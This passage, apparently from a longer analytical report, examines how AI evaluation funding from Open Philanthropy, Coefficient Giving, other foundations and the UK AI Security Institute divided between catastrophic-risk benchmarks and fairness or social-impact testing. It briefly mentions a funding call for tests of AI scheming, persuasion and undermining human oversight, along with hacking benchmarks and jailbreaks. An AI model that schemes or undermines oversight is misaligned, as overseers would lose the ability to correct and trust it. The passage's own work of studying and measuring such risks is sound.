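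Later events give this argument some support. In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models probably couldn't yet greatly increase the number of people able to use such weapons. Eight months later, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It did so as a precaution, because it wasn't sure whether its models had crossed the threshold. A funder who waited for that uncertainty to arise would have had very little time to commission a test.

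The defence holds only if the danger is grave and reasonably likely, the tests give useful warning, and somebody acts on the results. Critics dispute the likelihood, and anyone who gives more weight to harm people already suffer will set a higher bar for speculative dangers. It is harder to answer the objection that testing may not be the best remedy even if the danger is real. Karnofsky himself notes that tight enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A donor worried about engineered pandemics might therefore do more good by paying for those controls than for another benchmark.

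The tests themselves carry risks. Shevlane and colleagues warn that others could make models more dangerous by training them on the test problems, that publishing a result might encourage a weapons programme, and that a reassuring score could lead a company to release something unsafe. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a plausible argument that its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

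### The tests serve people who don't share the worry

The Carnegie Mellon benchmark could help an accountant judge whether software can do her job, even if she has no interest in human extinction. It could also help her employer and an economist studying automation. In a companion call, Coefficient Giving sought a wide range of research on what language models might do in the real world over the next few years, arguing that experts had no consensus and that policy depended on the answer. The case that funders filled a gap fits the broad aims of 2023 better than the narrower ones of 2025.

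The defence holds only if the same score is useful to people with different concerns, and often it isn't. Safety testers refine prompts, add tools and give a model more computing power to find the most it can do, because an attacker may put great effort into getting that performance. A business needs to know how the model performs in everyday use. A model that sometimes solves a hard problem after elaborate preparation may be a serious security concern and still be too unreliable to run a payroll, as the study of consistency by Rabanser and colleagues would suggest. Neither measurement would show whether the model treats a job applicant fairly.

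There is also some evidence against the hope that better tests would bring sceptics and worried experts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an experiment in April and May 2023, before the first call, in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The researchers paired optimists with pessimists, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The most informative question anyone found, whether an evaluator would discover highly dangerous abilities in a model before 2030, reduced the gap by only 1.2 points.

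Open Philanthropy had cited this study, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change people's minds. The result points that way, but the effect is very small. The study had only 22 participants, who imagined a future test result instead of reacting to a real one, so it can't rule out a larger effect in practice. However, two years later METR (2025) reported that experts still disagreed significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some expected automated AI research to transform the economy, and others doubted its effects would be so dramatic.

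Some people who are very worried about AI don't find the tests useful either. When an Open Philanthropy staff member announced the 2025 call on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called developers' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and said that benchmarks like Cybench could not inform any decision. The staff member replied that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not govern releases in the long run. The staff member conceded that such benchmarks were imperfect and would need to be harder before anyone could rely on them, but pointed out that policymakers and developers were already using the results.

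## What the calls for proposals asked for and which projects were paid

Funders published their rules for applicants, and Open Philanthropy published many of the resulting grants, so anyone can check which subjects the funders favoured. Open Philanthropy's $25 million call in 2023 excluded fairness research. It also excluded some research that people worried about catastrophe would have welcomed, and it allowed a good deal of work on ordinary jobs.

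### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

On 10 November 2023 Open Philanthropy announced two calls for proposals. Under the larger one, it expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project for benchmarks of LLM agents. It wanted to know how close agents were to replacing or outperforming people in occupations that employ a large share of the workforce, causing large-scale destruction (such as killing thousands of people or spreading bioweapons), or greatly speeding up research and development, particularly in AI. An applicant could therefore qualify by testing only whether an agent can do a bookkeeper's job.

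Each project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent acts on something outside itself, such as a virtual computer or the internet, along with results for at least one agent. Open Philanthropy would not consider proposals to measure "alignment, values, ethics, or fairness", and gave StereoSet, a test for stereotypes, as an example. A researcher could apply for money to test whether an agent can do a recruiter's job, but not whether it treats applicants equally.

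That rule also excluded tests of alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Another rule excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests when someone tries to trick it. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe care a great deal about both kinds of test. Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted to measure how competent agents are when they don't refuse. It sought tests of what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave, which excluded much of AI safety as well as fairness.

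This makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy singled out fairness research for exclusion. But the researchers it turned away did not all have the same alternatives. By 2025 it was directing people whose ideas didn't fit its evaluation call to two other calls, on technical AI safety and AI governance. An alignment researcher would clearly fit the first, while someone studying biased hiring would have to argue that the work belonged under governance.

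Open Philanthropy also excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents and projects that applied language models to good causes, such as helping doctors or translating less common languages.

Open Philanthropy neither named everyday reliability as a goal nor banned it. It prioritized tasks from real professions because it wanted high "construct validity", meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, for instance through partial credit, so that a benchmark could give advance warning.

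In exchange, Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, a cost of thousands of dollars per run, and results that varied between runs. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, would want to measure that variation. Open Philanthropy also left out resistance to manipulation, even though it found it plausible that poor resistance was holding back commercial use.

Open Philanthropy would also accept scoring by human judgement, so the difficulty of scoring fairness doesn't explain why it excluded fairness research. A funder willing to pay experts to grade an agent's work could have paid them to grade its treatment of job applicants. Fairness research may still lose out in the field as a whole because fairness is hard to score.

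The call also shows how small and closely connected the evaluation field was. Open Philanthropy named METR's tasks as an example of eligible work and suggested that applicants use METR's tools. It disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation had incubated METR. In a forum post about the new calls, Cotra wrote that METR, then called ARC Evals, could not apply because of this marriage. Even without a grant, METR stood to gain influence if applicants adopted its way of building tests.

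Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, two of the researchers whom Open Philanthropy thanked for comments on a draft, later led projects that won a combined $3.8 million under the call. Some of the people who helped shape the rules therefore went on to work under them, but this isn't evidence of favouritism, since funders often consult the people best placed to do the work.

### The companion call on real-world impacts

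The second call, Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, was more open to work on everyday reliability. Its suggestions included polling users, interviewing companies that deploy agents, and collecting thousands of examples of people using language models at work. Open Philanthropy also suggested randomised trials like one by Harvard Business School researchers, who found that consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but some others worse. A manager deciding whether to buy a chatbot would learn more from that result than from a hacking score.

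Open Philanthropy didn't include bias among its suggestions here, but didn't explicitly exclude it either. The slides for its webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, listed the exclusions common to both calls: projects to build more capable agents, tests of misalignment and of vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and most toy settings. A study of how landlords' use of chatbots affects tenants might have been eligible if the applicant could show that it shed light on the near-term impact of language models.

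Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under the companion call, because they would vary more in how much they served its priorities. It encouraged people whose ideas fitted the benchmark call to apply there instead. It closed the companion call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, about 7% of the $27 million it granted through the two calls. Some of the $2 million funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

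### Which benchmarks got the money

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, publish a short description of each grant. At least 17 grants came from the call for agent benchmarks, and they add up to $17.8 million, or 71% of the $25 million. Three of them have award dates after Open Philanthropy closed the call, so they may not be part of the $25 million. The other 14 make up 61% of it.

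| What the benchmark measures | Recipients | Amount | Share of the 17 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stanford, New York University, University of Illinois, Straumli | $6,214,350 | 34.9% |
| AI research | Algorithmic Research Group, Stanford, Princeton, Boston University, Matthew Kenney | $3,949,389 | 22.2% |
| Biology research | FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | 16.5% |
| Software engineering | Princeton, Berkeley | $1,785,486 | 10.0% |
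| Checking and repeating published research | Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | 9.5% |
| Office work and data science | Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge | $1,065,145 | 6.0% |
| Forecasting | Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | 0.6% |
| Making money | Harmony Intelligence | $54,270 | 0.3% |
| Total | | $17,814,890 | 100% |

Projects on hacking received the most money. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists $2,937,000 for Liang's project on attacks by agents, and its *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists $2,077,350 for a similar one. The other two grants were $800,000 for hacking tasks, listed in Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation*, and $400,000 from Open Philanthropy to Straumli.

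The five grants for AI research paid for tests of different parts of a researcher's job. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* describes an $880,000 experiment, led by Hashimoto, on whether agents can come up with ideas for machine-learning projects. Open Philanthropy's *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark* lists $756,396 to test whether models can carry out academic research in machine learning. Two more grants were for measuring how much agents could speed up AI development. One was for $1,052,500, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*, and the other was $397,350 from Open Philanthropy to Matthew Kenney. The fifth grant was $863,143 from Open Philanthropy for Narayanan's project at Princeton.

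Biology is harder to classify. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records the largest single grant, $2,946,250, to a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems that can do science. FutureHouse presented the 2,457 questions in its *LAB-Bench* as a way to track progress toward automating research. They cover skills such as finding facts in papers and looking things up in databases. Any biologist needs these skills, including one trying to make a weapon, so a safety institute and a drug company could both use the score.

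The grant to the Center for Open Science has an even weaker connection to mass harm. *Benchmark* (2024), a project description, appears to cover the same work. The team planned to compare models' judgements with the results of earlier attempts to repeat studies in psychology and other social sciences, and with experts' estimates of whether the findings of at least 2,400 papers would hold up. They could then check whether models were too quick to trust bad findings or reject good ones. They also planned guidance on how models could help experts check research. The project is closer to a reliability study than to a test for dangerous capabilities, although a model that could do all the checking itself might speed up research considerably.

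The other grants paid for more ordinary work. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Good Ventures' *University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark* lists a grant of $739,866 for another. Good Ventures also lists $547,452 for the Carnegie Mellon project. Open Philanthropy gave $517,693 for the Cambridge data science benchmark and $100,000 for the forecasting benchmark.

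Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* lists the smallest grant, $54,270, for a test of whether agents can make money by themselves. The amount is a little surprising because Open Philanthropy's call had praised technology executive Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. Good Ventures updated the amount in June 2025, so the original award may have been different.

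How much of this counts as catastrophic-capability testing depends on which subjects are included. Open Philanthropy filed all 17 grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so the figure is 100% by its own labels. It is 35% if only the hacking benchmarks count, 57% with AI research added, and 74% with biology added as well. Also counting software engineering, because it is an ingredient of AI research, would raise it to 84%.

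The 74% figure seems the most reasonable for judging what attracted the money, since Open Philanthropy named hacking, AI research and bioweapons among its concerns. It is too high as an estimate of the share of work that is useful only for preventing catastrophe. The share is lower when counting grants instead of dollars, at 59% (10 of 17), because the hacking and biology projects were expensive.

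If all 17 grants belong to the $25 million, hacking, AI research and biology received between 52% and 81% of it, depending on how much of the unidentified $7.2 million went to them. Leaving out the three late grants lowers the minimum to 45%. There may also be a fifth hacking grant. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists $1,721,079 for a cybersecurity benchmark at the University of Maryland, dated October 2024. If that grant came from the same call, hacking's share of the identified money would rise from 35% to 41%.

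The grants seem to cover a narrower range of subjects than the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy asked about occupations that employ much of the workforce, but the projects on ordinary jobs mostly involve programmers and other office workers. None of the 17 projects is about nursing, teaching or customer service. Open Philanthropy's webinar slides gave three examples of benchmarks it might fund, on hacking, medicine and mathematics. At least four grants went to projects on hacking, but none of the identified grants went to projects on medicine or mathematics. Applicants may have sent in few good proposals on medicine, or Open Philanthropy may have preferred proposals on other subjects. A list of rejected proposals would help distinguish between these explanations.

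### Did the grants help build more capable AI?

Some people in the AI safety community disliked these grants because they feared that Open Philanthropy was funding the progress it considered dangerous. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that at least two of the grants went to professors who build agents. Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton describes building agents as his research goal, and Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon had co-founded a company that was developing an open-source software agent. Together their projects received about $1.6 million.

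A grant like this could speed up AI by supporting a laboratory that also builds agents, or by giving developers a score to compete over. Investors might also take a high score as evidence that agents are ready for business. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner, but thought better measurement was worth it.

Open Philanthropy addressed the risk partly by excluding projects that were mainly about improving agents. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, said at the webinar that researchers would need to put some effort into building a capable agent, because a weak one wouldn't show what existing models can do, but he expected measurement to take most of the effort. The *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* slides add that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private. This would work less well for a benchmark meant to settle a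 public argument, because sceptics would want to inspect the tasks.

Before launching the calls, Cotra also asked 47 experienced people working on existential risk from AI whether going ahead would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first reactions were less enthusiastic. Only 16 instinctively liked the plan, and 11 felt torn. One respondent worried that evaluations would create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to a bad result.

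The survey is fair evidence that Cotra wasn't ignoring a general objection among her colleagues, but weaker evidence that the grants were a good idea. As a commenter pointed out, Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the respondents' field, chose whom to ask, and opened by telling them she wanted to launch the call. The replies were also not anonymous.

The wording also makes the survey less useful for settling the dispute over fairness. Cotra told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, meaning whatever else she could have done with the money and time. That made sense for finding out whether the calls would be harmful, but opportunity cost is what the fairness critics care about. One supportive respondent raised it anyway and put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%.

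The two grants probably did little to speed up AI development, since companies selling coding tools already had strong reasons to build and test agents. But the complaint shows a problem with treating all these projects as safety research. The forum poster saw Narasimhan's benchmark as help for people building commercial agents, while a fairness critic could count its funding as more money for catastrophic risk.

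### The narrower call of 2025

By its second call for evaluation proposals, Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about what it most needed. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for benchmarks, research on evaluation methods, and better access for outside testers. The new benchmarks had to focus only on global catastrophic risk, a restriction the 2023 call did not have, according to the full text now published by Coefficient Giving.

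Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in four capabilities:

- **AI research and development:** doing many or all of the tasks of top AI researchers and engineers.
- **Mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments:** working out winning strategies in new competitive situations, from games to the pursuit of real-world resources, without special preparation for each.
- **Undermining human oversight:** abilities such as scheming, persuasion, and a model's awareness of its own situation.
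- **Cyberoffence:** ideally a whole attack from start to finish, with scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do.

Open Philanthropy also asked for much harder tests than it had in 2023, when it wanted the most difficult tasks to take an expert a few hours. It now expected applicants to look for tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. The Carnegie Mellon benchmark of web-based office work would probably not have qualified, because its designers would have had to show that an agent needs those skills to cause a catastrophe.

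Biology was not on the list. Coefficient Giving expected models to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, including biology and weapons development, so it treated AI research as an early indicator for them. Applicants could still propose a biology benchmark if they could explain, step by step, why a catastrophe would require the ability they wanted to test. Open Philanthropy also remained interested in biology. In March 2025, it recommended $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts working together would do on a virology test for AI models, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

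Coefficient Giving was more open about research on methods, and would consider work on any capability as long as the lessons could carry over to dangerous ones. It asked how to detect test questions that had leaked into training data, how to estimate statistical error, and how much scores depend on the wording of a prompt. The last question overlaps with the study by Rabanser and colleagues, but Coefficient Giving was mostly looking for the prompt that brings out a model's best performance. Someone planning to use an agent for customer service would care more about how badly it performs when customers phrase things awkwardly.

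At least one large grant from the call went to this kind of general work. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* lists $1,922,145 for Hashimoto to develop measurements that depend less on factors such as style. Good Ventures also records a $680,000 grant for Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois hacking project, to study what we can learn about capabilities from benchmarks. Open Philanthropy recommended that grant through its separate call on AI governance. Neither project is about fairness, but better methods could help people who measure it.

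Coefficient Giving also asked about outside access, including what auditors need to know about a model's training, what legal protection they should have, and how they could inspect a model without putting it at risk of theft. It asked these questions with catastrophic risks in mind, but the answers would also help bias auditors, particularly if developers became willing to disclose more about how they trained their models.

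### How the developers' calls compare

Anthropic's 2024 offer to fund outside evaluations was broader than either of Open Philanthropy's benchmark calls because it included societal impacts. A plan to measure social harm could therefore qualify for funding from Anthropic, an AI developer, but not under Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks. The list of topics doesn't show what Anthropic actually funded, though, since it could have invited proposals on societal impacts and still spent nearly all the money on evaluations of weapons risks.

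The industry's shared fund chose a narrower set of subjects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) says that the fund issued calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, and the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Eleven recipients shared more than $5 million. Biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving left off its list a few months later, had its own call. Synthetic content, which includes faked images and voices, comes closest to social harm, since people already use it for fraud and harassment. Fairness was not a named subject, though a study of agents' everyday reliability might have qualified under agent evaluation.

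## How much money each kind of evaluation received

In late October 2024, a poster on the forum LessWrong used the public grant database of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, to sort that year's technical AI safety grants by subject. The grants totaled $28 million, of which about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and everything else. These figures are rough. The poster spent a few hours on them, classified most grants by name alone, and expected some of the labels to be wrong.

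Most of the evaluation grants counted in the $19 million came from Open Philanthropy's $25 million call for agent benchmarks, so adding the two figures would count many grants twice. The call ran from November 2023 to July 2024, while the $19 million covers only 2024 grants that had reached the database by late October. The $25 million is the most reliable figure on either side of the dispute, because it was all for evaluation and Open Philanthropy had already awarded it.

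### Did testing crowd out other safety work?

The poster's complaint, which had nothing to do with fairness, was that Open Philanthropy was paying for tests while neglecting research on how to make AI systems safe. Its funding for technical safety, excluding evaluations, had fallen by about 80% since a peak in 2022. The poster feared that the tests would reveal when frightening AI systems emerged without stopping anyone from building them or making anyone act once they existed.

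The poster also divided the grants into "direct" safety work, such as interpretability, and "investment", which would bring benefits later, and found that most of the money went to investment. But evaluations counted as investment and made up 68% of the total, so this finding adds little to the first one.

An Open Philanthropy employee agreed with most of the post, but thought test results could make people more willing to adopt safeguards, especially expensive ones, by showing what models can do and how quickly they are improving. The employee also said that comparing 2024 with earlier years was unfair because the total was incomplete: two months of the year remained, and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of training through a separate programme.

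Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety giving for all of 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than the tally. If both figures cover the same kinds of grant, evaluation's share for the year was between 41%, if none of the missing money was for evaluation, and 80%, if all of it was.

The size of the fall in funding for other technical work is just as uncertain. A drop of 80% to $9 million implies that this work received about $45 million in 2022. If all the extra $18 million went to this work, its 2024 funding was $27 million, and the drop was only 40%.

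Either way, the fall doesn't show that testing pushed out other research. According to Coefficient Giving, a shortage of useful research paradigms had been one of the main obstacles to progress on technical safety, but by early 2025 more capable models had made experiments easier, and the main obstacles were money and talent. It put out a call covering several research directions, and its technical safety giving more than tripled to $157 million in 2025. Evaluation would have had to take about $130 million of that, five times the value of the whole benchmark call, to leave other technical work with no more than $27 million. If testing did crowd out other safety research, it probably didn't do so for long.

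### What other foundations pledged

On 1 November 2023, nine days before Open Philanthropy announced its call, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) says they had "collectively committed" the money, but MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they were "already investing" it, so at least some of it wasn't new. The White House didn't say over what period the money would be spent.

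The pledge was eight times as large as the benchmark call, but it was for work on AI and society in general. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) describes efforts to protect elections from disinformation, give workers a say in how AI affects their jobs, redesign computer science education and include civil society in negotiations on international rules. The closest match to evaluation is a plan to hold AI companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias. A grant for that could pay for a bias benchmark, a lawsuit or a campaign, and Omidyar Network doesn't give separate amounts.

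The next large pledge came in October 2025, when MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten foundations, six of which had joined the 2023 pledge. The coalition promised $500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Evaluation isn't one of the five subjects, though security includes holding companies to high standards when AI drives cars or decides who gets a loan. Some of the money goes through a pooled fund, and the foundations also make their own grants.

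The first grants from the pooled fund give some idea of what the coalition supports. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations and sets aside another $10 million for an open call. The largest grant, $3 million, is for a project led by Data & Society that will start with discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. Ten other organisations received $500,000 each for work such as policy research, journalism and advice to colleges.

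None of the Ford Foundation's grant descriptions mentions benchmarks. However, one recipient, Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, says one of the three questions it is working on is how to assess AI agents as early in their development as possible. Its grant therefore includes some money for work related to evaluation, but it's impossible to say how much.

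These foundations spend little on tests, so their pledges can't be used to estimate spending on social-impact evaluation. They may have good reasons for spending their money elsewhere, since a journalist who exposes a discriminatory welfare system may help its victims more than another benchmark would.

The two groups of funders also overlap. The Packard Foundation joined both pledges and helped pay for the industry's shared AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum says that fund totals more than $10 million and lists its supporters as including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a donor concerned with existential risk. Assigning each foundation to one side of the dispute would misclassify some of Packard's money.

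### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money each year than Open Philanthropy spent on its entire benchmark call. DSIT, the science ministry, allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Under its budget to 2029/30, DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million in each of the following four years.

Only part of the UK AI Security Institute's budget pays for tests, because its more than 100 technical staff also work on preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human control. But the budget understates the institute's resources for testing, since it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

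The UK AI Security Institute's tests don't all concern catastrophic risks. In May 2024 it reported on models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. In July 2025 it described a joint exercise with other countries that tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or could be a fraud risk, both of which are problems a bank or its customers could have today.

The institute's "systemic safety" grants come closer to the critics' concerns because they pay for research on protecting services that now use AI, such as hospitals, transport and financial markets. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes an £8.5 million fund with a first phase of £4 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports more than 300 applications for 20 awards of up to £200,000. Some projects may test how reliable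 AI is in these settings, while others may design safeguards.

The UK government later offered £5 million through a Challenge Fund for research on AI security and safety. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million from several partners by February 2026. That money is for alignment research, so it doesn't count as evaluation funding.

A full comparison would have to include American public money. The National Science Foundation has supported research on fairness in AI and on safe learning systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ARIA, a programme that examines the risks and impacts of AI in realistic use. NIST also housed the American AI safety institute, which, according to the White House, was to evaluate dangerous capabilities and write guidance on harmful discrimination. Its budget would therefore need to be split between the two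 kinds of evaluation. British figures alone understate government spending and probably make it look more focused on catastrophic risk than it was.

### Much larger sums in 2026

By 2026 the AI safety funders had far more money to give. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It separately committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

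A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. For instance, Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year. The renewal will expand Epoch AI's benchmarking, but also its data collection and its research on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for alignment research at a new organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving's total commitments can therefore grow much faster than its funding for evaluation.

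The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is another source of new money. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it paid out only about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which first managed the developers' shared fund.

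Much of the $1 billion is for medicine, jobs and community programmes. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation includes independent testing under model safety, along with industry standards and basic research. Zaremba's definition of model safety also includes truthfulness and reliability, so some of this money could pay for the kind of testing that critics thought was neglected.

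The foundation also supports work on AI and society that has little to do with evaluation. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism. The nonprofits can spend the money on any AI product or on none.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for AI safety funders that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. It says that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, well above the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports. It doesn't give a figure for evaluation.

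The main figures differ in what they cover and in how definite they are:

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks | $25 million | November 2023 to July 2024 | Granted | Evaluation |
| Open Philanthropy, LessWrong tally | $19 million of $28 million | 2024, to late October | Granted | Evaluation, within technical safety |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $46 million, then $157 million | 2024, then 2025 | Given | Technical safety, including evaluation |
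| Coefficient Giving, wider AI safety work | $168 million, then $351 million | 2024, then 2025 | Committed | Technical safety, security and training |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Since late 2023 | Raised; one group of grants exceeded $5 million | Safety research, including evaluation |
| Ten foundations | More than $200 million | No period given | Committed, partly under way | AI and society |
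| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from October 2025 | Pledged | AI and society |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Budgeted | Testing and other safety research |
| UK systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | In phases from October 2024 | Budgeted; £4 million in first phase | Safety of services that use AI |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | 2026 | Being finalised | Safety, security and effects on young people |

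### How the denominator changes the answer

Evaluation grants, counted alone, probably favored catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's benchmark call gave $13 million to $20 million to work on hacking, AI research and biology, and fairness research wasn't eligible. There is no comparable figure for social-impact evaluation, but the ten foundations could have matched the entire benchmark call by spending only 12.5% of their $200 million on it.

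The first Humanity AI grants suggest that they spent less than that. Partnership on AI received $500,000, about 6% of the $8 million awarded. Evaluation's share was about 2% if a third of that grant paid for work on assessing agents, and about 6% if all of it did. Applying those shares to the $200 million gives roughly $4 million to $12 million for social-impact evaluation. Tests in Open Philanthropy's three catastrophic-risk subjects would then have received from slightly more than social-impact evaluation to five times as much.

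That estimate relies on a single grant from 2026, made by a somewhat different group of foundations, so it is little better than a guess. It could easily be too low, because an organisation with a general grant might audit a hiring tool as part of a campaign, and nobody would record the money as an evaluation grant. Open Philanthropy's benchmarks are much easier to find because their names usually include the word "benchmark".

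Catastrophic-capability testing looks small next to all philanthropic money for AI and society. The $19 million in the LessWrong tally was about 11% of what Coefficient Giving committed to its wider AI safety work in 2024. Adding the ten foundations' $200 million lowers that share to 5% if they spent it all that year, or 9% if they spread it evenly over five years. Some of the $19 million paid for tests of ordinary office work and software engineering, so the share for catastrophic risk was even lower.

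But this wider count also shows how much more money AI safety funders had for work other than evaluation. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone committed three and a half times Humanity AI's planned yearly average. That gap is relevant to critics who think the money influenced careers and public debate, even if little of it paid for tests. The count is too broad to support a claim about evaluation in particular, because it includes security, alignment research and student programmes.

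The third possible denominator is all spending on testing, whoever does it. If the British institute spent its whole budget on tests, Open Philanthropy's $19 million in grants would be about 18% of the two combined. Including developers' own testing would lower the share further, for example to about 9% if developers together spent $100 million a year, or about 3% if they spent $500 million.

Even with full access to a developer's accounts, it would be hard to tell which of those numbers was closer to the truth, because an engineer who checks whether a new version of a model still writes working code is both testing and building it. University research is also hard to count. A doctoral student on a general stipend might design a bias test and have colleagues check it for free, and the cost wouldn't appear in any list of evaluation grants.

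Including all this work could remove or even reverse the tilt toward catastrophic risk. Companies have to check that their products work before selling them, and they probably do much more of that than testing for biological weapons. But outsiders can't use results that stay inside a company, while a grant for a public benchmark can have more influence than its size suggests. Cybench and LAB-Bench, for example, had this kind of influence once the British institute adopted them.

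## Which kinds of benchmarks grew

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published many new AI safety benchmarks, on subjects from privacy to loss of human control. Nobody seems to have used a single method to count catastrophic-capability and social-impact benchmarks over those years, so there is no reliable figure for how their shares changed. Most existing counts cover only one point in time. The few that cover several years either combine all kinds of safety research or leave out the main tests for bias.

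Comparing counts by different teams doesn't show which kinds of benchmarks grew. If one team finds 83 bias tests in 2023 and another finds 20 in 2026, the second team probably searched different sources or used a stricter definition.

### The field in October 2023

Weidinger and colleagues provide the best baseline, since they closed their survey a month before Open Philanthropy's first call. They listed every evaluation they and their reviewers knew of that had published results for a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images, audio or video. They sorted the evaluations by six areas of harm, by type of output, and by whether they covered the system alone, people using it, or its effects on society.

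They found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as a model stereotyping a group or leaving it out. Even this relatively well-covered area had large gaps. Sixty of the 83 covered only text, and about 14 dealt with gender and occupation, for instance whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Several tests for discrimination considered only two genders or only skin colour. They found very few evaluations of harm to people's autonomy, the environment or the economy, and few that studied users or society. Before the grants began, social-impact evaluation therefore consisted mostly of tests for stereotypes in text.

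The survey doesn't include a matching number for catastrophic risk. Its "malicious use" area combines weapons with fraud, and another area combines hazardous information with leaks of private photographs. Weidinger and colleagues released their full list, so another team could re-sort it into categories that fit this dispute.

### Counts that cover several years

The broadest series counts papers on responsible AI at leading AI conferences. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the total at 992 in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. The total had risen every year since 2019, so the growth began long before the grants at issue. But it can't show whether evaluation shifted toward or away from catastrophic risks. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) groups safety with fairness, transparency and governance, and many papers on these subjects don't introduce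 a benchmark.

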